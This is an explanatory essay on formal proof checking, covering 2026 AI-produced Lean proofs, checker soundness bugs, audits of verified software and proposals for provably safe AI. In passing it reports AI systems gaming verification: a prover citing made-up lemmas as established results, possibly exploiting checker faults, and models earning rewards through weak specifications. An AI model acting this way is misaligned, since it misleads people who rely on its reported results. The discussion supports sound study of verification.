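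For many theorems, a proof guarantees truth as long as the checker's logic is consistent. If Fermat's Last Theorem had a counterexample, Lean could confirm it by calculation, which would contradict the proof that there isn't one. So if Lean's logic is consistent and proves the theorem, the theorem is true. The same argument works for any claim that has a checkable counterexample whenever it is false.

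Consistency doesn't guarantee that a logic is right when it proves that a certain program eventually stops. If the program actually runs forever, there may be no finite calculation that reveals this. For example, we can add to a consistent system the axiom that the system is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, the new system is still consistent, but it proves that a program searching for a contradiction in the old one will eventually find one. Nobody suspects Lean's logic of a flaw like this. People trust it on such claims because mathematicians have a clear idea of what its axioms describe and have used closely related ones for about a century.

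## Case reports from AI mathematics in 2026

For decades, people mostly used proof checkers on theorems they already believed. In 2026, AI systems began to produce formal proofs of open problems, which had no known answers to compare the results with. A few of these proofs have a good public record of who checked what.

### Nine open questions from Erdős

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe running an AI agent on all 353 Erdős problems then in the Formal Conjectures collection. For each problem, the agent received a Lean file with the statement and a `sorry` where the proof should go. A language model drafted a proof, Lean returned error messages, and the model revised its draft. Markers in the file showed which parts the agent could change. A separate program then checked that the agent had not changed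 the statement and that the proof was complete. The team stopped work on a problem if 3,000 sessions produced no proof.

The agent settled nine problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each, not counting the cost of the 344 failed searches. The nine results fall under seven numbered problems in the online catalogue, two of which have two parts each. Two of the results settle variants of the listed problems, and one of these variants is a generalisation that Erdős never asked about.

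Lean checked the proofs, and experts on the team then compared each Lean statement with the original question. In problems 125 and 741(i), the agent's proofs depended on an unintended reading of "density".

Problem 125 concerns numbers of the form *a* + *b*, where *a* has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and *b* has only those digits in base 4. For example, 9 is such a number, because 4 is 11 in base 3 and 5 is 11 in base 4. The question is whether these numbers have positive density among the whole numbers. The agent's first proof used *natural density*, the value that the share of such numbers up to *N* approaches as *N* grows. If the share kept swinging between 10% and 20%, the natural density would not exist, and the answer would be "no" for an uninteresting reason. The corrected statement uses *lower density*, which would be 10% in this example. The agent then proved that the lower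 density is zero, which is a stronger result because a set with positive natural density can't have a lower density of zero.

Some of the Lean statements also contain a blank for the answer. For problem 125, the theorem has the form "*blank* if and only if the lower density is positive", and the agent filled in `False`. Logically, it could also have filled in "the lower density is positive", which would make the theorem true but worthless. So someone has to check what the agent put in the blank as well as the statement.

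In the failed searches, the agent often left one lemma unproved, and that lemma restated the whole problem in slightly different words. Telling the agent not to do this didn't help. In a prose proof, a reader might mistake such a lemma for progress, but Lean flags the `sorry` that stands in for the missing proof.

The team also had a model formalise 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the right first few terms of the sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review found to be new and correctly formalised. The manual review was necessary because checking the first few terms can catch a wrong definition of the sequence, but not a wrong statement of the conjecture about it.

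Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can say what it means. The agent solved a question from Ben Green's list of open problems in combinatorics, but only for real-valued functions, and Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search found a likely counterexample to the complex-valued version, and the agent proved that it was one.

*h1* (2026) describes a later AI prover and lists eight results from Formal Conjectures, two of which needed their statements corrected first. Including the Erdős results, 4 of 17 statements needed correction. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the argument that misstatements are more common among the statements AI systems prove than among those they are given.

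In Tsoukalas and colleagues' search, members of the team that built the agent confirmed the statements, although anyone can now read the published proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a later set of 68 formal conjectures for testing AI systems, goes further toward independent review. It takes 50 statements from Formal Conjectures, and an AI pipeline wrote the other 18. According to Epoch AI, Thomas Bloom, who maintains the catalogue of Erdős problems, checked each of those 18 against the original problem.

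### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture in Lean. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda accepted it.

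The disproof was wrong. Leonardo de Moura, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the failure to two unrelated faults. Lean's kernel was missing a type check, so it never inspected one place in the proof. Nanoda did inspect that place, but it was missing a different check. The disproof had an expression there that the old version of nanoda would accept.

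On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, and the release note for the corrected version is dated the same day. Jeremy Chen had independently reported nanoda's fault, which was fixed about a week before Gopinathan's report. So anyone who kept both programs up to date was protected again by the end of the month.

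The kernel fault also got past `comparator`, the strongest check that Lean's manual describes. lean4lean had the same fault, a risk its author had warned about, because he had copied that part of the official kernel. Ordinary proofs were in much less danger because Lean's usual front end would have caught the error. Only code that hands a definition directly to the kernel could reach the fault.

It is unclear how an AI-assisted proof came to combine two faults that people were discovering at about the same time. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report on nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that models had become strong enough to find such faults. This has some support, since Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was fixed on 22 July.

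The incident shows that the value of a second checker depends heavily on where the wrong proofs come from. Suppose each of two checkers accepts one faulty proof in a million, and their faults are unrelated. A proof with an accidental error would get past both about once in a trillion times. But someone who knows both faults can write a proof that gets past both every time. A model that tries many proofs and keeps what the checkers accept can also find such a proof, which is why the developers now want more checkers and harder tests of the existing ones.

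It probably also helped that the claim was startling. If the same trick had produced a proof of something mathematicians expected to be true, people would have had less reason to look for a fault.

### The Lean code of the autumn

Anthropic's 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September. It tested whether an AI system could write a valid formal proof of that length. The theorem was hardly in doubt, since Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995 and experts had studied it for three decades. The theorem's statement needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone who knows a little Lean can check in a minute that it was formalized correctly. Kevin Buzzard compiled the proof successfully, which was a useful outside check but did not yet test it with several kernels.

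The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October were a harder test because many of the results were new. In his Xena post of 12 November, Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, which would be about 325, but later in the post he gives the figure as 290, which is 40%. He may have been counting different things. In 38 or so of the papers, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and subtracting these from 290 leaves about 250, or 35% of the release. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published while some of the formalisations were still unfinished.

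The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. Lean's kernel would normally catch such an error, because the next step would no longer follow. Buzzard says that before concluding that a paper with Lean code is right, one has to check that the Lean statement matches the paper, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof doesn't exploit a fault in Lean. For many of the OpenAI papers, nobody had yet done all four checks. Buzzard had no reason to expect failures and stressed that anyone could run the checks.

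Shortly before his post, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. As with Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians had already accepted a proof, though the proof of the classification was spread over thousands of pages.

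The proof is less of a worry here than the statement. The file containing the statement imports more than 900 files and 250,000 lines of Lean, and about 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that fix the statement's meaning. The definitions include most of the sporadic groups, the largest of which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, so nobody can check a definition by listing the group's elements. Reading the definitions at a minute per line would take about 93 hours, which is a small effort compared with the proof, and a few experts could share the work.

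### The Riemann Hypothesis

There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the best simple estimate is too high by about 130. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of such errors to the points where the zeta function, ζ(*s*), equals 0. The input *s* is a complex number, which one can picture as a point on a plane. The function equals 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann Hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the vertical line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. If so, the primes stray from the estimate about as little as possible. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros lie on the line, but this does not prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros.

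On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, published a four-page note claiming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*, the note lists 20 steps of his work with Claude, dated between 6 October and 16 November. The argument in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he thought unreadable, so he published about 17 million lines of Lean instead.

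There were good reasons to be suspicious. People have announced hundreds of failed proofs of the hypothesis over the past century, and Anthropic had gone public the day before. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that Alpöge called himself poorly versed in automorphic forms, the field on which the proof rests, and credited the model with a key idea. His belief in the proof was therefore weak evidence, but nobody had to rely on it.

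#### The statement

Alpöge used the one-line formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib instead of writing his own. It says that for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because ζ is undefined there, although Mathlib assigns it a value anyway, as it does for 2/0.

The line is short only because Mathlib defines ζ elsewhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that developed the theory and the formal statement. If the definition of ζ were wrong anywhere except at 1, it would contradict one of two theorems proved in Mathlib. The first is that ζ(*s*) equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … whenever the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and the second is that ζ is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function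 has both properties away from 1.

The paper appeared in a refereed journal sixteen months before Alpöge's announcement, so its authors couldn't have adapted the statement to his proof, and mathematicians had time to find mistakes in the statement. The classification of finite simple groups lacked this protection because its key definitions came from an AI-generated library.

#### The checks

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement saying they "hereby certify that both the statement and the proof" are correct (Mint, 2026). The Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean endorsed it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the tests. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* and iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* describe the log as it stood on 22 November. The table arranges the results by Buzzard's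 four questions.

| Question | Result by 22 November |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | The proof uses Mathlib's definition, and the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the statement |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 modules compile without errors |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Two comparison tools matched all five main theorems, which depend only on Lean's three standard axioms |
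| Does it exploit a fault in Lean? | nanoda and con-leche accepted the full proof; the official kernel and lean4lean accepted every module separately |

To keep any malicious code in the library from interfering with the checks, the testers worked from an *inert export*, a 61,570,595,788-byte file that lists the definitions and proofs but contains no commands to run. Dozens of people built the library independently and obtained the same file, according to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*. An independent rebuild on a machine without a network connection also matched it byte for byte. The matches show that everyone was checking the same proof and that no single computer had corrupted it, but not that the proof is valid.

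The full proof is also quick to check. Xataka reports that Nanoda took 28 minutes with 80 threads running in parallel, which is about 37 hours of computing in total. A person reading 100 pages a day would take nearly seven years to read the proof.

On 22 November two more tests were still running, including the official kernel's recheck of the whole export. The kernel had already accepted each module, but checking a single module assumes that the theorems it imports are correct. The nanoda and con-leche runs on the full export cover that gap, so the unfinished tests mainly offered extra assurance.

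#### Checkers with proofs of their own

After the Collatz incident, agreement between several checkers no longer seemed quite enough. This time, two of the checkers came with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. Mint names these two as con-leche and con-ron, while ENTER.CO names nanoda and con-leche. Mint's version is more plausible, because it follows the joint statement and because nanoda had a soundness bug only four months earlier.

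Unlike a good record, a proof of soundness covers every input, including those that an attacker or a model would choose.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions. Someone has to write down Lean's rules before proving that a checker follows them, and a mistake there would carry over to the checker. A proof about a program's source code doesn't, by itself, cover the compiler and the computer that run it. And because of Gödel's theorem, a proof that Lean's logic is consistent needs assumptions from outside that logic. ENTER.CO reports that the guarantee rules out exploiting a defect in Lean's logic, but this is true only if those assumptions hold.

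These remaining doubts are small. To use invented numbers, suppose one in a thousand claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis is correct, and a wrong one would pass all these checks one time in a million. By the odds formula, the odds that a claim that passes is correct are about 1,000 to 1. According to Xataka, Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the probability of something being amiss is "approximately zero".

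On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a proof of the generalised Riemann Hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Brian Conrad had studied the proof for several months and sent comments. According to Playtech's *Un matematician anunță că a rezolvat cu ajutorul AI o problemă*, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models, and that it couldn't be accepted until those problems were resolved. Masullo may yet repair the proof, but months of expert attention had given less assurance of its correctness than a kernel gave for Alpöge's much longer argument within a day.

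#### What nobody has checked

Alpöge also believes that his method settles the generalised hypothesis, which is the same claim about a wider family of functions. The Lean code covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to ζ. According to iXBT, the checks don't extend to broader classes, so readers still have only his word for those.

Nobody outside the project has compared the 250,000 pages of ordinary argument with the Lean code. The certificate doesn't depend on those pages, but if they contain an error that was corrected only in the Lean code, anyone who learns the argument from them will learn the error too.

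Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said no human understands it yet (quoted by ENTER.CO). Mathematicians know roughly where it starts. A version of the Riemann hypothesis for finite fields has been a theorem for decades, and Alpöge and Claude set out to carry that idea over to the original problem. According to NTV's *1 milyon dolarlık bilmece. Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann Hipotezi'ni çözdüğünü duyurdu* (2026), Brian Conrey, a leading expert on the hypothesis, found the notes seriously complicated and expected that simpler ways exist. Alpöge plans to simplify the argument and write it up, and Tao expects that understanding and explaining the strategy will take time. No version for human readers had appeared by the end of November.

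The Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't accepted the proof as a basis for its million-dollar prize. Its rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a paper published in December 2026 couldn't qualify before December 2028. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying in early December that the rules predate AI and that "we haven't decided". UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that the institute will consider the award once formal verification is complete.

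This caution is compatible with the certificate. The rules require acceptance by a community, and many of its members want to understand a proof before they accept it. NTV's *Levent Alpöge 1 milyon dolarlık ödülü alabilecek mi?* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told the BBC he was excited about the result but found it a little unsatisfying that nobody fully grasps the proof. He was not complaining about the evidence that the theorem is true.

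### Why famous cases don't give a success rate

Companies announce the problems their systems solve but rarely list the ones they fail to solve, so readers usually can't tell how often the systems fail. Tsoukalas and colleagues did report both, and their agent solved nine of the Erdős problems and failed on more than 97%.

Public lists of AI results on Erdős problems have the same weakness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, says the best-known list combines very different activities. The list includes formalisation work on 184 problems and literature searches on 77, both more than the number of entries in which AI worked alone. The survey also warns against treating the 13 correct answers from Google's earlier run on 700 problems as a success rate, because nobody had confirmed that all 700 were open.

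Even a fair sample would be too small, since five correct proofs in a row would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 45%. But a single case can show that something is possible, and one false disproof showed that two independent checkers can fail together.

Famous proofs also get far more scrutiny than ordinary ones. Publishing Lean code makes a check possible, but someone has to want to run it. Dozens of people rebuilt Alpöge's library within days, and specialists ran several kernels on it. But after the Riemann certification, Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had yet checked OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations.

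A system that succeeds with formal proofs can still be unreliable when it writes without a checker. In the Erdős search, the agent settled nine open questions, but some of its best drafts on unsolved problems relied on lemmas that it had made up and described as established results from the literature. The researchers discovered this when they looked up the lemmas. Without Lean, a reader would have had to separate the valid proofs from these drafts by hand.

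## Formally verified software and claims about the physical world

A program is *formally verified* when a proof checker has accepted a proof that it meets a specification. Such a proof covers every input, but it guarantees only what the specification requires, and only if the trusted base works.

### Proving that a program sorts

Suppose a program has to sort lists of numbers in ascending order. A first specification might require that, for every input, no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the program meets the specification, even though the program doesn't sort anything.

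Adding "and the output contains the same numbers as the input" rules that program out. This has to mean that each number appears as many times in the output as in the input, or a program could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 and still pass.

Insertion sort meets the full specification. It starts with an empty list and inserts the input numbers one by one, each in front of the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof has two steps:

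1. Inserting *x* into an ordered list gives an ordered list with *x* added once. Everything before *x* is smaller, everything after it is at least as large, and nothing else changes.
2. The empty list is in order. If the list is in order after some number of insertions and contains exactly the numbers inserted so far, step 1 shows that the same holds after the next insertion. So it holds after the last one, however long the input is.

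The program can still be too slow for its user, because the specification doesn't mention speed. Given a million different numbers already in order, this version of insertion sort makes about 500 billion comparisons.

A program can also be insecure even when its output has been proved right. Leonardo de Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives the example of an encryption library in which one branch of the code depends on the secret key. The output is always right, but an attacker could learn about the key by timing the program. Trying to prove that the running time doesn't depend on the key would expose the fault, because the proof would fail.

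### When a model writes the specification too

A bank might ask a model for a verified program that removes duplicate payments from a list. The model could specify that no payment occurs twice in the output and prove it, but a program that always returns an empty list would meet that specification. A better specification also requires that every payment in the input still occurs in the output, and that nothing new appears. Even then, someone has to decide what counts as a duplicate. If the specification treats two payments of the same amount to the same recipient on the same day as duplicates, the verified program will delete a real payment when a customer buys the same coffee twice that day.

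De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", whereas a model can pass tests by hard-coding the expected values. This is true of proofs if the specification is fixed. But if developers reward a model for finished proofs and let it choose what to prove, it can earn the reward by choosing specifications that are easy to meet. He also argues that proving exposes wrong assumptions that a program and its tests share. It does if the assumption makes the proof fail, but it won't expose a misunderstanding that the program and the specification share.

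People have left gaps like this too. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, a verified system that keeps several servers in agreement. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and IronFleet had code to ignore the second copy. The researchers disabled that code by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require duplicates to be ignored. A repeated request to withdraw money could then take the money twice. IronFleet's developers said they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, but they added a comment to make the omission clear.

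Fonseca and colleagues turned their trick into a general test: a tool breaks the program at random and reports any broken version that still passes verification. The tool needed 18 attempts on average to find such a version of one IronFleet function, and 8,015 for another. They also recommend proving consequences of the specification to see whether any are absurd. They proved from IronFleet's specification that a counter could reach any value after a single "add one" request.

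De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, it could try every possible order of the numbers until it finds one that is ascending. This is too slow for a long list, but it is easy to read. The model then writes a fast program and proves that the two always give the same result.

In two benchmarks from 2025, language models did much better when they were given the specification than when they had to write it. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave models 12,504 specifications and asked for a program and proof for each. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language in which an automatic solver does much of the proving, 44% in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. The three sets contained different problems, so the language isn't the only reason for the gap. Amitayush Thakur and colleagues asked models to write the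 specification too, and to prove it equivalent to a hidden one, which rules out specifications that demand too little. The models then had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. The best system completed one of the 161 problems.

Models have improved a lot since then. By February 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had used Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. According to de Moura, Claude needed little guidance and had no special training in proving theorems. The new library is called lean-zip, and its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. Claude picked the size limit because it was enough to complete the proof, not because of anything to do with compression.

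This theorem doesn't show that lean-zip makes files smaller, because two programs that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. It also doesn't show, by itself, that other programs can read the files. The evidence that they can comes from zlib's existing test suite, which lean-zip passed, so confidence in this verified program still depends partly on tests.

### Where auditors found the faults

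If the proofs work, any faults in verified software should be outside the proved part. Researchers have tested this prediction several times.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published a study of C compilers, the programs that translate C code into instructions for a processor. They generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared what the compiled programs did. They found faults in all eleven compilers they tested and reported more than 325 in total. One of the eleven was CompCert, which comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning.

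Six of the errors in CompCert's output came from its unverified front end, which reads the C code. One of them made a test of whether −1 is at most 0 or 1 come out false. Two more errors came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The researchers also found a handful of crashes. They found faults in the middle stages of translation in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert, and six years of processor time turned up no wrong output from its newest version. Regehr, a member of the team who later returned to testing CompCert, notes that anyone who wants to trust the proof also has to make sure that its formal descriptions of C and the processor are right.

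Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months studying IronFleet and two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs. They searched specifically for bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the servers reach agreement, and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems.

Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for example, crashed when a request arrived in more than one piece. Three were in the verification tools. IronFleet came with a 64-bit prover and 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on starting, and a second bug made the build program report success despite the crash. Until someone noticed, the build program would have accepted any program, even one containing a supposed proof of a contradiction.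 The false acceptance rate *f* of the whole process was 100%, even though the prover's logic was fine.

The third audit was of lean-zip. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes setting a Claude agent to attack it in April 2026, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the code was verified. The agent ran the program 105,823,818 times on altered and malformed inputs over about 19 hours, and found two faults:

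- The part of lean-zip that opens archives believed whatever file size an archive claimed. An archive of 156 bytes that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
- The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on while it runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. A 64-bit number starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so for *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum came out as 23. The program could then write far more data than it had reserved space for, which attackers can often exploit.

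Lean (2026) lists the repair of the runtime in the release notes for version 4.29.1, dated 14 April.

| Audit | Faults in the proved part | In the specification or machine model | In the trusted base or other unproved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, wrong output only | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last row is weaker evidence for the value of proof than the first two, where the researchers were looking for wrong behaviour. In the last, the agent was mostly looking for memory errors, and the design of the Lean language prevents most of these whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about the program. In its own summary of the attack, Claude credited Lean's type system. The attack was therefore a poor test of the theorem that decompression restores the data.

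#### A disputed case

Libcrux is a library of verified cryptography from the company Cryspen. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Symbolic Software (2026), Kobeissi's firm, also lists errors in formal specifications, unproved axioms, and false proofs that went undetected because the build system doesn't check proofs by default.

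Cryspen (also called CE Labs) replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software rejects this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026). Both firms have a stake in the answer, and they disagree partly about what "bug" and "verified" mean. Code that meets a wrong specification contains no error that the proof should have caught, though its users still get wrong results. But if nobody ran the checker on a proof, it is hard to see in what sense the code was verified.

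Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) acknowledges that HACL*, an older verified library, has had several bugs in nine years of use. That is a small number for 135,000 lines of generated code. Someone choosing a library can't tell from the word "verified" which parts have proofs, so developers need to specify those parts when they publish the proofs.

### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

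In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that nobody can prove what a running program will do. A proof is about an abstract object, such as an algorithm or the text of a program, and follows from axioms about how each instruction behaves. But a running program is a physical process, and only experiments can test whether a chip obeys those axioms, so a conclusion about the chip can never be more certain than the experiments. A group of computer scientists protested in a letter that Fetzer had misrepresented their field, since they had never claimed to prove anything about the physics of hardware.

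Fetzer's logic is sound, and some of the faults found in the audits are the kind he described. Verdi's proof applied to a network where requests always arrive whole, but its server ran on one where they sometimes don't. CompCert's proof applied to a processor without the limit that real PowerPC chips have.

Another example is differential privacy, which protects people in a database by adding random noise to published statistics, so that nobody can tell whether a given person is included. The textbook proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that although the proofs are correct, rounding in the programs based on them leaves patterns in the noisy results that can reveal the original data.

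Yet engineers could repair all these faults by extending the proof to cover more of the machine. CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover some of the code where Yang's group had found errors. SampCert, a verified system that AWS uses for differential privacy, adds whole-number noise, so its proofs are about numbers that a computer can represent exactly. According to Lean (2026), SampCert's code doesn't go through Lean's compiler, so users have to trust a separate program that extracts the code.

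Proofs can't cover every layer of a system. A proof about a chip's design can catch a wrong entry in a multiplication table, but not a transistor that fails next year or a bit that radiation flips. The audits don't show how much these physical faults matter, because they covered software errors, and Fonseca and colleagues deliberately excluded hardware.

So Fetzer was right that a proof never makes people certain how a physical machine will behave. But with a proof, they only have to doubt a list of assumptions, rather than every input to every program. Thousands of programs share many of these assumptions, so the fault in Lean's runtime put every Lean program that used the affected function at risk, but a single repair protected them all.

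### Translating ordinary language into logic

Most chatbot answers aren't programs and come without a specification, but Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a way to check some of them with logic. *Prove It, Part 1* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) introduces it with the example of a lender whose chatbot tells a customer that 8% down is enough for a mortgage, although the lender's policy requires 20%.

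The service, called automated reasoning checks, first translates the written policy into variables and rules. The rule here would be

**if the customer qualifies, then the down payment is at least 20% of the price.**

When the chatbot answers, a language model translates the answer into the same variables. In this case, the translated answer is that the customer qualifies and the down payment is 8%. A *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a set of logical statements true, then checks whether the rules and the answer can all hold at once. They can't, so the answer contradicts the policy, and the service can identify the rule it breaks.

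An answer can also be consistent with the rules without following from them. Suppose the chatbot says that a customer with 25% down qualifies. The rule requires at least 20% down, but that may not be enough to qualify, since the lender may also require a certain income. To check whether the answer follows, the solver searches for a case in which the rules hold and the customer with 25% down does *not* qualify. It finds one, so the policy doesn't settle whether the customer qualifies. A company that blocks only contradictions would let this answer through.

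Buliani and colleagues write that a valid result has no confidence interval, because "the proof either exists or it does not". This is true of the solver. If the solver works correctly, the translated answer follows from the translated rules and the stated facts. The guarantee doesn't cover the translations, because language models produce them, though people review the rules.

Suppose the translator makes a small mistake and writes "20% of the loan" instead of "20% of the price". A customer who pays $50,000 towards a $300,000 house borrows $250,000, so the payment is 20% of the loan but only 16.7% of the price. The solver finds no conflict with the rules, and the customer gets a wrong answer with a certificate. The same can happen if the policy document is out of date or the customer entered an incorrect income.

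The article gives no error rates. In 2025 AWS, which sells the checks, advertised them as "up to" 99% accurate, so the figure is a seller's best case. Accuracy also doesn't determine *f*, since a checker that accepts every answer is 99% accurate when 1% of the answers are wrong.

AWS researchers reported a more useful figure in a paper that year, soundness above 99%, which they describe as a near-zero rate of false positives. Their system translates a statement several times and uses logic to check whether the translations mean the same thing. Requiring the translations to agree should lower *f* but also reject more correct answers. It won't help when the model misreads a sentence the same way every time.

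The closest independent evidence comes from mathematics, where LeanSide misrepresented students' incorrect steps far more often than their correct ones. The same may well happen with mortgage rules, although they are much simpler than proofs. An outside test of the AWS checks would have to use answers known to be wrong, preferably from real chatbots, and count how many pass.

A second AWS product avoids part of the problem by checking an AI agent's actions, such as a request to read a customer's file. Such a request is already machine-readable, so no language model has to interpret it. Buliani and colleagues say that the agent can't get round the rules through a hallucination or a malicious prompt, because the check runs outside the agent. This is a strong guarantee against forbidden actions, but it doesn't prevent harmful actions that the rules allow, such as sending a wrong answer to a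 customer the agent is permitted to email.

### Can a proof cover the effects of AI on the world?

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending this kind of guarantee to what AI systems do in the physical world. Their framework has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or that the probability of harm stays below some bound.

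Suppose an AI system fills a 1,000-litre tank and must not let it overflow. According to the world model, water flows in at no more than 8 litres a second, the gauge is off by at most 15 litres, and the valve takes at most 10 seconds to close. The system starts closing the valve when the gauge reads 900 litres. The tank then holds at most 915 litres, and at most 80 more flow in before the valve shuts, so it never holds more than 995 litres. This proof covers every pattern of inflow that the model allows.

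If the valve rusts and takes 15 seconds, another 120 litres can flow in and the tank can overflow. The proof is still valid, but it is about a different valve. In general,

**probability of harm ≤ probability that the world model is wrong + probability of harm proved within the model.**

If a certificate limits the probability of harm to one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that the model leaves out something important, the total probability of harm can be just over 2%. A better proof would hardly change this number.

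Andrew Dickson argued later in 2024 that for the most serious dangers the world model won't be good enough. Proofs work on systems with complete rules, and current physics, chemistry and biology don't supply them for anything as complicated as a human body. His example is proving that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful. To predict exactly what a new virus would do, one would have to simulate years of its activity inside a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

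Even with the right rules, simulating a body requires knowing its initial state. Google's map of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson also points to the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers used formal methods to check the landing software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. By one estimate he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

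The tank example shows that a useful proof doesn't always need complete rules. That proof needed only three upper limits, which engineers can measure and add a margin to, and didn't require knowing how water moves. Defenders of the proposal make a similar point about DNA. They had suggested machines that provably can't produce *certain* pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about the machine, but no simulation of patients. This is far more realistic, but it guarantees less because a new virus won't be on the list.

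Dickson's objection is strongest where nobody knows what to limit. A chatbot's sentence may be harmless to one reader and mislead another, or become misleading once someone posts it out of context. Nobody has a limit like "at most 8 litres a second" for what people will do with a sentence. De Moura raises the related difficulty that a specification for a medical device or a voting system also reflects values. Writing the specification down lets people inspect those values but doesn't settle whose values should count.

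#### Proof as one layer of protection

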